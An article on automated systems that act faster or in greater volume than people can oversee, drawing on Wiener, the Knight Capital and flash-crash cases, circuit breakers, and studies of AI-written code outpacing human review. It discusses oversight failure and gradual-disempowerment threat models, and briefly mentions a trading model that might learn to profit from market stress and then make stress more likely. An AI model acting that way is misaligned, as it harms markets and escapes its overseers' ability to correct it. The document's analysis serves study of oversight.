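# Loss of Human Comprehension and Oversight as Automated Systems Outpace People

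## What the concern is and where it comes from

Loss of human comprehension and oversight is a concern in AI safety and technology policy about automated systems that act too fast, in too great a volume or in ways too complex for people to understand or correct. It covers trading software, weapons, programs that recommend targets to soldiers, and AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. It also touches employment, since firms that move work to machines often move some of the judgement too. Most parts of the concern were in print by 1962, well before the current AI industry.

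### Wiener's argument and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, coined the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His early warnings were largely about people. As *The history of digital ethics* (2025) recounts, he wrote in 1950 that one group might use machines, "helpless by themselves", to increase its control over everyone else. Wiener (1960) later argued in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a machine can escape human control without being more intelligent than the people around it.

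Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they make. But they might understand it only after it has finished its task, and he would not promise that they would do so even within generations. When a machine does a narrow job much faster than a person, it has already acted by the time anyone works out what it was doing, and criticism is then useless. His everyday example was a driver who sees the danger and reacts but still hits the wall.

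Machines that learn made the problem worse. The simplest game-playing programs of the 1950s gave each feature of a position, such as pieces won or freedom of movement, a fixed weight and chose the move with the highest total, so an opponent could learn their habits. Newer programs periodically reviewed the record of past games and reset the weights to match the games that had ended in a win. Wiener reported that such a program could beat its own programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that this technique leaves designers and operators without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions, while there might still be time to step in.

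Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that it has no will and, apart from rare malfunctions, puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

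This is a good answer to someone who thinks the machine has turned on its owner, but Wiener's argument did not depend on that. A program can follow its author's rules exactly and still do damage before the author notices. Samuel's own account of his checkers program concedes most of what Wiener's argument required. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports that Samuel told the business magazine *Fortune* the machine won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it carry out in a few seconds a plodding analysis that would take a person years. A person therefore could not check the analysis before the machine's next move.

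Samuel's stronger argument was that people must understand a task better than the machine does before they can program it, so their control grows with their understanding. If that were true in general, Wiener's lag could never grow very long. Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acts independently of its makers. According to Burck, he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

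In comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still described Wiener's fears as "largely unjustified" and his later preoccupation with them as "almost paranoid". But Samuel admitted that computers had far exceeded Wiener's expectations in handling information, and that Wiener would have worried even more if he had foreseen this.

### Michael's report on cybernation

Wiener's 1960 article said little about jobs. Donald Michael linked Wiener's subject to jobs in *Cybernation* (1962), a report for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a Californian research centre. He used the word "cybernation" for automation and computers taken together. He quoted Wiener at length and also described the Perceptron, a counterexample to Samuel's claim that understanding comes first. The Perceptron learned to recognise shapes, but its designer could not predict how well it would do so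 while it was learning.

Michael cited union statements that manufacturing had lost 1.5 million blue-collar jobs in six years. The US Census Bureau needed 4,100 statisticians for its tabulations in 1950 and 50 in 1960. He expected automation to spread to service work and then to middle management.

The other half of the report is about who will be able to judge the decisions that computers help to make. Michael thought governments would have to use computers, because only machines could process so much data in time to act on it, and that only people who knew a program's assumptions could weigh its results. Under the heading "The Inevitability of Ignorance", he imagined a government that opened up its raw data, its programs and even parallel computer systems for rival parties. He argued that most people would still be unable to tell whether a program was sound or whether the policy based on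 it was appropriate. This had already happened in military planning, where secrecy kept from laymen what they probably would not have understood anyway, and some officers did not fully appreciate how the programs related to the real world.

Michael expected that nobody would turn back from automation, partly because of competition. He quoted an official at an electrical company who said the only question was how far and how fast to automate, because "If you don't, your competition will." Firms would mostly stop hiring rather than fire people, so the harm would appear late, and in one town or industry at a time. By then the equipment would be running. A firm that wanted to go back would have to pay to remove it and rebuild the old way of working, without knowing whether its rivals would do the same. Unions that might have resisted would have lost members and leverage to the machines. Michael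 considered a moratorium but rejected it because he thought it would halt most new technology and much of science.

Michael's timetable was poor. He expected that within two decades machines would think as well as most middle-level staff and would do most of the routine work open to them. Nearly twenty years later, Samuel observed that the fully automatic factory had still not arrived, and that a growing economy's demand for data processing had kept down the number of white-collar workers displaced. The 1962 report is therefore weak evidence about employment. Its claim about public ignorance holds up better because Michael was describing arguments over defence and the economy that he could already see, though he supported the claim with examples and no measurements.

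Wiener returned to the subject in his book *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated August 1963. He wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural". He also gave a reason besides speed and competition for handing decisions to machines, which is that people like to shift responsibility for a dangerous decision on to a device that they cannot fully understand and that looks objective. This idea partly resembles automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation, or the absence of a warning, over contrary evidence.

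### Comprehension, oversight and the loop

Wiener and Michael both wrote about two abilities that are easy to confuse. *Comprehension* is being able to explain why a system acted as it did and predict what it will do in a new situation. *Oversight* is being able to notice a wrong action, judge it and change the outcome in time.

A person can have comprehension or oversight without the other. Wiener's driver understands why the car is still moving and correctly predicts that it will hit the wall, but cannot stop it. A dispatcher at a haulage firm might have no idea how the routing software works, yet see that it has sent a lorry towards a bridge that closed this morning and phone the driver. She can catch this mistake only because she learned about the closure from another source. To catch a mistake that no outside information revealed, she would have to understand something of how the software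 works. A loss of comprehension therefore tends to weaken oversight.

Engineers and soldiers usually describe human supervision by where the person stands in relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. Another of Wiener's examples illustrates the possible positions. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

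- **Human in the loop:** the system cannot act until a person approves. The factory waits each morning for the owner to sign off the day's run.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The line runs, and the owner keeps an eye on the stock figures with a switch within reach.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts with nobody approving its actions or standing by to stop them. This is roughly the factory that Wiener described.

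These labels describe a person's place in the process but give little indication of what that person can do. An owner who approves every production run from a sheet that lists output but not sales is in the loop, but he can still go bankrupt. David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, raised a harder case in *Science* in the early 1960s. Burck reported their fear that military computers would react too quickly for the people nominally making the judgements to make them.

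### What effective oversight requires

To oversee an automated system, the person in or on the loop needs usable evidence, time, authority, and a means of changing the outcome, all at the same time.

Wiener illustrated the need for evidence with a comparison from neurology. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but still cannot stand up, because he cannot sense his body's position. Likewise, the power to change a machine's course is useless to people who lack the information to know when to use it. The evidence also has to be usable, and a log of ten million entries won't help someone who has a minute to decide.

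The *intervention time*, T_i, is the time people need to detect a fault, diagnose it, decide what to do and make a stop take effect. T_h is the time from the first wrong action to irreversible harm. Oversight needs T_i < T_h. Wiener traced much of the danger to people and machines working on "two distinct time scales". People can be too slow even when the harm takes months, as in the bottle factory, whose owner was ruined before he found out what was happening.

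In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. He has evidence of the problem, since he can see the water rising, but he lacks the means of changing the outcome. Wiener remarked that if the boy had had to search his master's library for the right spell, he might have drowned before he found it. A way to stop an automated system may likewise exist in a manual or with a contractor and still not be available within T_i.

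Wiener's stories are less useful for understanding authority, because his drivers and factory owners answer to nobody. In a large organisation, the person who spots a fault often lacks the authority to stop the production line. Michael saw the same problem at a national scale. An agency able to control who automates, when and where would need very wide powers, and he saw no reason to expect it to get them before the crisis it was meant to prevent.

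### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the concern comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. In some settings automated systems outrun the people responsible for them, who then lack usable evidence, time, authority or a means of changing the outcome.
2. Competition between firms, armies and states spreads these systems anyway, because whoever holds back expects to fall behind.
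3. As the systems spread, people lose the means of taking control back, such as skills, staff, older equipment and bargaining power.
4. Where such systems control enough, an error that nobody can correct in time can be catastrophic.
5. So people may come to depend on systems that can do catastrophic harm and that nobody is in a position to stop, without anyone having chosen that result.

The claim that systems act faster than their supervisors can respond is empirical, and it is the easiest of the four to check. For a given system, one can measure how long operators take to react and how long the harm takes to happen. It is much harder to tell whether people are losing control of automated systems in general. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the gap as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), the capability of AI systems at a given time minus society's capacity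 to understand, monitor and interrupt them, but point out that neither quantity has an agreed unit. A widening gap also doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may have margin to spare.

The claim about competition is also empirical, and people have disagreed about which way the effect runs. Michael thought that competition forces companies to adopt automation. Burck thought it protects against the worst uses of automation, because nothing would leave a company more exposed to smart competitors than handing its responsibility over to a machine. Which of them is right about a given market probably depends on whether firms see the losses from bad decisions before they see the savings.

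The claim that people will lose the ability to take back control from automated systems is a forecast. Evidence on skills, costs and staffing is relevant to it, but extensive delegation alone does not establish it. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The premise about catastrophe is partly empirical, since it depends on how much damage an uncorrected error could do in a particular system, but it also requires a judgement about how much damage counts as catastrophic.

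The premises also have to be true of the same systems. Samuel's checkers program, for example, surpassed its author but harmed nobody. Even a well-documented case from one setting supports the conclusion about another only if the two are alike in the relevant ways. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step in such a chain of reasoning needs its own evidence.

The argument holds even if machines have no goals of their own and every system does just what its builders built it to do, as the bottle factory did. In the better-known story about dangerous AI, a highly capable system with its own goals deliberately acquires power and resists the people who try to stop it. Samuel's point that a machine has no will counts against that story but not against this argument. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, has a separate category for harms of this general kind,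 in which no single institution is primarily responsible for creating the problematic technology. Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people lose influence over society without any sudden takeover, as machines gradually replace them in its institutions. It extends the same reasoning to society as a whole.

The two dangers can still occur together, and a mistaken purpose matters much more when no one can stop the machine. Wiener warned that if people use a machine that acts so fast and irrevocably that they cannot interfere once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

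## When machines act faster than people can react

If the intervention time T_i is longer than T_h, people cannot prevent the harm, but its size still depends on how late they are. In the simplest case a faulty machine does damage at a steady rate r until someone stops it, and the total damage is

D = r × T_i, where T_i = t_detect + t_diagnose + t_decide + t_act.

If the rate varies, D is the sum of the damage done in each moment before the stop. Faster machines have a larger r, but the people supervising them are no quicker, so T_i barely changes. A mistake that costs a firm little when a clerk makes it by hand can therefore ruin the firm when software repeats it a thousand times a second.

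The best-measured cases come from stock and futures trading, where exchanges record the time of every trade.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. For about 45 minutes one morning in 2012, its software mistakenly bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

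Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

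In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at retail investors. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and short positions of about $3.15 billion in other stocks. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

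Dividing the loss by 45 minutes gives an average r of about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. This average is only a rough guide to what the delay cost, because the true rate varied and part of the loss depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions. If Knight had stopped the router within a minute, it might have lost close to the $7.5 million it lost in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices.

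Each part of the intervention time went badly:

- **Detection:** from about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 automated e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff did see large positions building up once the market opened at 9:30. But the monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when volume was high.
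- **Diagnosis:** the positions were building up in an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. They did not use the e-mails to find out.
- **Decision:** Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The router stayed connected while technicians looked for the fault.
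- **Action:** in one attempt at a repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so more customer orders now set it off.

That last mistake shows a weakness in the simple formula, which treats the rate of damage, r, and the intervention time as independent. People who are short of time may misdiagnose a fault and increase r.

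Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have stopped the router almost at once. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. The SEC also found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

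The Knight case therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that people could not stop this software by hand before it did enormous damage. Ordinary precautions could have prevented that damage. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers connected directly to exchanges to have controls against erroneous orders and excessive exposure.

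### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At Knight, one firm's software was broken, but in the flash crash two years earlier, most of the programs involved seem to have worked as intended. A flash crash is a fall and recovery of market prices within minutes or less, driven largely by automated trading.

The official report is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length and analyzes every account that traded the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The two are not fully independent, because the official report drew on an early version of this analysis.

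Investors were already nervous that day about the debt crisis in Greece. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a large mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its existing shareholdings. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale would take.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell many times a second, were among the first buyers, but they hold very little for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 most active intermediary accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and that slower market makers never held more than about 1,500. They could absorb only a small part of a 75,000-contract sale, so they soon had to sell contracts, often to each other.

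The CFTC's economists called the result "hot potato" volume. Gary Gensler, then the agency's chairman, explained in Euromoney's *Securities trading* that much of that day's volume was positions moving back and forth within seconds, and that the large order still had to find buyers willing to hold longer. The selling program measured volume without distinguishing between these two kinds of trading, so it sold faster as volume rose, even though the market had not yet absorbed what it had already sold.

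By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. To profit from small price differences, some traders had bought E-minis while selling the corresponding shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. Shortly before the low point, the high-frequency traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini market, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day.

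At that second the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-mini trading. Its Stop Logic was designed to detect when a chain of automatic sell orders was about to push the price outside a set range, 6 index points for the E-mini. For five seconds traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it did each morning. Prices steadied at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise.

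The plunge was brief, according to slides the SEC (2010) prepared later that month from initial data. The S&P 500 was 4.35% below the previous day's close at 2:40, 8.58% below between 2:45 and 2:47, and 4.90% below at 3:00. An official who needed ten minutes to detect the problem and reach a decision would have been ready to act only after the low had passed.

The pause was a simple measure that appears to have worked, but a single event can't establish this, because buyers might have returned anyway once prices had fallen far enough. The pause also didn't protect other markets, and many shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover, partly because small investors had left standing instructions to sell if prices dropped. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. This is an example of tight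 coupling, in which a fault spreads between connected systems before anyone can isolate it.

### How long it took to explain the crash

Most prices had recovered by 3:08 p.m. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page lists preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report on 30 September, 147 days after the crash. The final report made no specific recommendations for preventing another crash, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

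In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing large orders with the intent to cancel them, so as to mislead other traders about supply and demand. They said his orders had contributed to the crash. Sarao does not appear in the 2010 report. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not settle how much of the crash he caused.

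The role of the large seller is also disputed. The report did not name it, but the press widely identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. In a statement carried in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company said it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during the sell-off, and that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day. This is a weak defence, since the program sold almost half of the 75,000 in 13 minutes, when buyers were disappearing.

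Nanex, a market data company, had a better objection. It argued that the program never submitted orders that demanded an immediate buyer, and that it did most of its selling after the low point. The official figures are consistent with the second claim, because about 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at 2:45. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study of the seller's trades that contradicts the first claim. It found that half of the seller's sell orders were market orders, which do demand an immediate buyer. Nanex put more weight on floods of price quotes and delays in the data feeds that reported them.

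Views of the high-frequency traders changed too, even within one research team. In the 2011 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In the 2014 version, the team still found that the traders had contributed to the crash. The abstract of the *Journal of Finance* version omits this judgement and emphasises that the traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change as prices fell. Both findings can be true, because behaviour that is harmless on an ordinary day can do damage when a very large seller arrives and other buyers leave.

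Scott O'Malia, then a CFTC commissioner, drew a similar conclusion in remarks published by the financial news service Opalesque. He said the technology had not failed and "the algorithms operated as programmed". His colleague Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, thought there was "no one culprit". Wiener had worried that people might understand a machine's actions only long after it had finished. In this case, people did not fully agree on the explanation even afterward, although they had a record of every trade.

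### Price spikes shorter than a second

Unlike the fall in prices on 6 May 2010, some price movements are over before a person could notice them. On 7 October 2008, the share price of the bank Goldman Sachs fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and then immediately returned to its earlier level.

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched millisecond-scale price data to find out how common such movements were (*Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, 2013). Their preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), describes the search, which covered many US stocks on several exchanges from 2006 to 2011. They defined a crash as a price ticking down at least 10 times without ticking up and losing more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same movement upwards. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes.

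Johnson and colleagues argued that trading at these speeds differs in kind from trading over longer periods, when people and machines trade with one another. They found that crashes became frequent at durations below about 650 milliseconds and spikes at durations below about 950 milliseconds, which they interpreted as a phase in which only machines take part. In their model, very fast programs have time for only a few simple strategies, so many of them end up using the same one and push the price in the same direction.

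*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) offered a more mundane explanation. It examined 5,140 of these events from four turbulent months, September to November 2008 and May 2010, and traced most of them to American market rules.

The rules require traders to respect the best price displayed on each exchange, but not the prices behind it. An exchange executes an "intermarket sweep order" immediately, without checking prices elsewhere, but the sender must also send orders to the other exchanges to take the best prices displayed there. The rest of a large sweep order to sell can then use up all the buy orders on one exchange, down to very low prices, while other exchanges still have higher-priced buy orders behind their best ones.

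Golub and colleagues attributed about 68% of the events to sweep orders and another 5% to exchanges' automatic forwarding of orders. They could not classify the remaining 27.5%. The average event lasted 413 milliseconds, took about 19 trades and moved the price by 2.45%.

This is a serious but incomplete objection to the idea that fast machines produce such crashes whatever the rules. That a sweep order drove the price down does not explain why a program sent such a large order into a thin market, or why several did so together. The four months were also the ones with the most events, and calmer months may differ. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared several years of US data and found that liquidity, the supply of orders ready to trade, played the dominant role. This is consistent with a large order using up the few orders available, whether the rules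 or the programs made them scarce.

The explanations point to different remedies, but under any of them, an event that lasts 413 milliseconds is too short for anyone to step in. Golub and colleagues reported in 2012 that the Singapore Exchange's trading engine already answered an order in under 90 microseconds. At that speed, it could answer roughly 11,000 orders, one after another, in the second that a person might need to notice something odd. Traders and exchanges have kept competing to shorten these delays.

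It is less clear how much the events matter. Most prices returned to normal almost immediately, although Golub and colleagues found that buying and selling prices were further apart afterwards and that fewer shares were on offer. Some events do lasting damage. When the exchange operator BATS first sold its own shares to the public on 23 March 2012, the price fell from $15.25 to $0.0002 within 1.5 seconds, and BATS withdrew the shares from trading later that day.

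### Circuit breakers

The main countermeasure in financial markets is the circuit breaker, a rule that automatically stops trading when prices move too far. In the formula's terms, the breaker takes over detection, decision and action and leaves diagnosis to people, who can then work while r is close to zero. It does not require anyone to understand the cause of a crash. In May 2010, with only preliminary findings available, the SEC was already working with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks.

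The United States also had market-wide circuit breakers on the day of the flash crash, but the Dow Jones Industrial Average did not fall far enough to trigger them. The lowest threshold was a 10% fall, and the SEC's slides show the Dow down 9.16% at its lowest point. Under the rules at the time, even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m.

Regulators later replaced these rules. Trading in all US stocks now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day.

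Since 2013, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down has set a price band around each individual stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and no trade may take place outside it. During most of the day, the band extends 5% in each direction for most large stocks and 10% for most others, and it is wider for very low-priced stocks. If the best offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading for at least five minutes and then reopens it with an auction.

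The price band works instantly, so it can block even a crash that lasts a fraction of a second, as long as the fall is large. It would not have stopped the average event in Golub and colleagues' sample, because a move of 2.45% is well within the band. A price limit also does little for a firm like Knight, which needed limits on its own orders because it was losing money in 154 stocks at once, many of which moved only modestly.

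The system of trading pauses was severely tested on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy sent American shares sharply down at the opening. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and its price normally stays close to their value because traders profit from any gap. That morning many of the underlying shares had not opened or were themselves paused, so traders could not tell what a fund was worth or safely bet on the gap closing. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held, and some were paused repeatedly. The pauses stopped trading as designed, but they also removed information that traders needed, and the exchanges later changed their reopening rules.

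The market-wide halts performed better in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. Trading stopped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March when the S&P 500 hit the 7% threshold, and it reopened in an orderly way each time. The index never reached the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended.

But the halts did not prevent the losses, and on 16 March the index still finished about 12% down. The halts had not failed, because investors were reacting to real news, which a pause could not change. For the same reason, March 2020 is limited evidence about runaway software. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the halts, and the firms that ran them were among those that evaluated them.

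China's experience was much worse. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when it reached the second within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the scheme that night. Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors hurry to sell before a halt traps them. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so investors had good reason to sell quickly.

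Circuit breakers work because an exchange can refuse to carry out trades and a few minutes without trading are usually harmless. People cannot simply copy the method where no central body can stop every participant, as in the hypothetical "flash war" between opposing automated weapons.

### AI trading and the speed of financial crises

The programs in these cases mostly followed fixed rules. Central banks and economists now ask what will happen if traders hand more decisions to AI models that learn their own strategies, or to AI agents that can act across several markets.

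The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that a crisis that once took days or weeks to develop could unfold in minutes or hours. In a crisis, a bank must decide whether to keep lending and trading or pull out before others do. Programs that have learned from similar data may reach the same answer at nearly the same time. Central banks traditionally decide during a crisis whether to lend, and to whom. Danielsson and Uthemann think this may be too slow and propose emergency lending that starts automatically under rules set in advance. It would act as the central bank's circuit breaker, but it may lend when it should not.

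The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI-based strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and react in the same way under stress. It also raised the possibility that a model might learn that it profits from market stress and then act to make stress more likely. The International Monetary Fund had recommended in October 2024 that authorities review how circuit breakers are set, in case AI trading makes sudden price moves more common.

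These are warnings about what could happen, and none documents a crisis caused by such models. Some evidence suggests the models may herd less than people do. In a 2025 Federal Reserve working paper, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee put language models through experiments that economists had earlier used to study herding among human traders. The models followed the crowd less than people did and relied more on their own information. However, when the researchers told them to maximise profit, they could be led to herd when that was the best strategy. The laboratory setting also leaves out most of what made 2010 dangerous, such as the disappearance of buyers and the connections between markets.

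The amount of AI trading is hard to measure. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, British financial firms classed only 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous. That figure covers everything from customer service to fraud detection, so it is a poor guide to trading, and it may now be out of date. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring firms' use of AI and lacked comparable data. Regulators therefore do not yet collect the data needed to test the prediction that AI will make financial crises too fast for central banks.

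## When machines produce more than people can review

Machines can also overwhelm their supervisors without working very fast. A program that proposes a change to a company's software every few minutes is slow compared with a stock exchange, and a reviewer may have days to find a fault before it harms anyone. If a hundred such programs run at once, the intervention time for any one change is still comfortably shorter than the time to harm, and each change can wait for a person's approval, but reviewers don't have enough hours to read them all.

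### The arithmetic of review

The time available for each item is

t = R × H / N,

where R is the number of reviewers, H is the hours each of them spends reviewing and N is the number of items that arrive in the same period. The number of errors that get past the reviewers is

M = N × e × (1 − s × d),

where e is the share of items that contain an error, s is the share of items that people inspect, and d is the detection rate, the share of errors they find in the items they do inspect. The two formulas are connected. When t falls, people have to inspect fewer items or spend less time on each, so s or d usually falls too. The same sums apply to insurance claims, or to the targets that a military staff has to approve.

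Suppose a team of ten reviewers checks 400 changes to a program each week, and each reviewer spends 20 hours on the work. They have 30 minutes for each change. If 5% of the changes are faulty and the reviewers inspect every change and catch 80% of the faults, they miss four faulty changes a week. Then the programmers get AI tools and submit 800 changes a week, with the same error rate.

| What the team does | Minutes per change inspected | Faulty changes missed per week |
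|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 30 | 4 |
| Inspects everything faster and catches 60% of faults | 15 | 16 |
| Inspects a random half as carefully as before | 30 | 24 |
| Inspects the riskiest half, which contains 80% of the faults | 30 | about 14 |
| Doubles the number of reviewers | 30 | 8 |

With output doubled and the same ten reviewers, the team misses three and a half to six times as many faults. Hiring ten more people restores the half-hour for each review, but it uses up some of the labour that the machines saved, and the team still misses twice as many faults as before. To get back to four missed faults while inspecting a random half of the changes, the error rate would have to drop from 5% to less than 1%. Choosing the riskiest changes to inspect helps a good deal, but only if someone can tell which ones are risky before reading them.

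### A company that doubled its output

Software is the best-measured case because programmers' tools record nearly every step. To change a program, a developer submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed edits. Normally a colleague reads it, perhaps comments, and approves it. Someone then merges the edits into the main version. If the change is a mistake, a developer can *revert* it, or undo it with another pull request.

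*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

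AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output after adopting AI tools with their output before, and with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same month. Using their preferred model, they estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. The increase does not look like padding, because developers trying to inflate the count would have split their work into smaller pieces, and the median pull request instead grew from 35 lines to 61. But the company was keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so most firms would probably see a smaller gain.

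The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. If each reviewer spent as many hours reviewing as before, they had about half as long for each pull request.

The company used AI tools to cover most of the shortfall in review. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but no one can tell which from the records.

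The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 at the end of the study, so the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. People commented on more pull requests than before, about 65 compared with 39, but the number with no human review grew faster.

### What a steady revert rate can show

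He and colleagues found little sign that the large drop in human review let more bad code through. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

A revert, however, records only a fault that somebody noticed and chose to undo. If q is the share of missed faults that end this way, then

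revert rate = e × (1 − s × d) × q.

At this company s, counting only human reviewers, fell from 0.89 to 0.68. If people catch 80% of the faults in what they inspect, this drop alone would let through about 58% more faults per pull request. The revert rate stayed level, so something else must have offset the drop, but the revert rate can't distinguish between three possible explanations. The new code may have contained fewer faults, the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or developers may have noticed or undone a smaller share of the faults.

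He and colleagues estimated that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. This suggests more faults, but without the company's records of reported bugs, they could not tell whether the fixes repaired new AI-written code or cleared a backlog of old problems. Revert rates also would not reflect code that works but is needlessly complicated, a problem other studies have found with AI coding tools.

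The evidence counts against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues read it the same way, but a slow build-up of faults could produce much the same evidence over ten months. To check for a build-up, a company could plant known faults and count how many its reviewers catch, or trace each later outage back to the review that let the fault through.

### Review in open-source projects

Similar signs appear in open-source software, where reviews are public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024.

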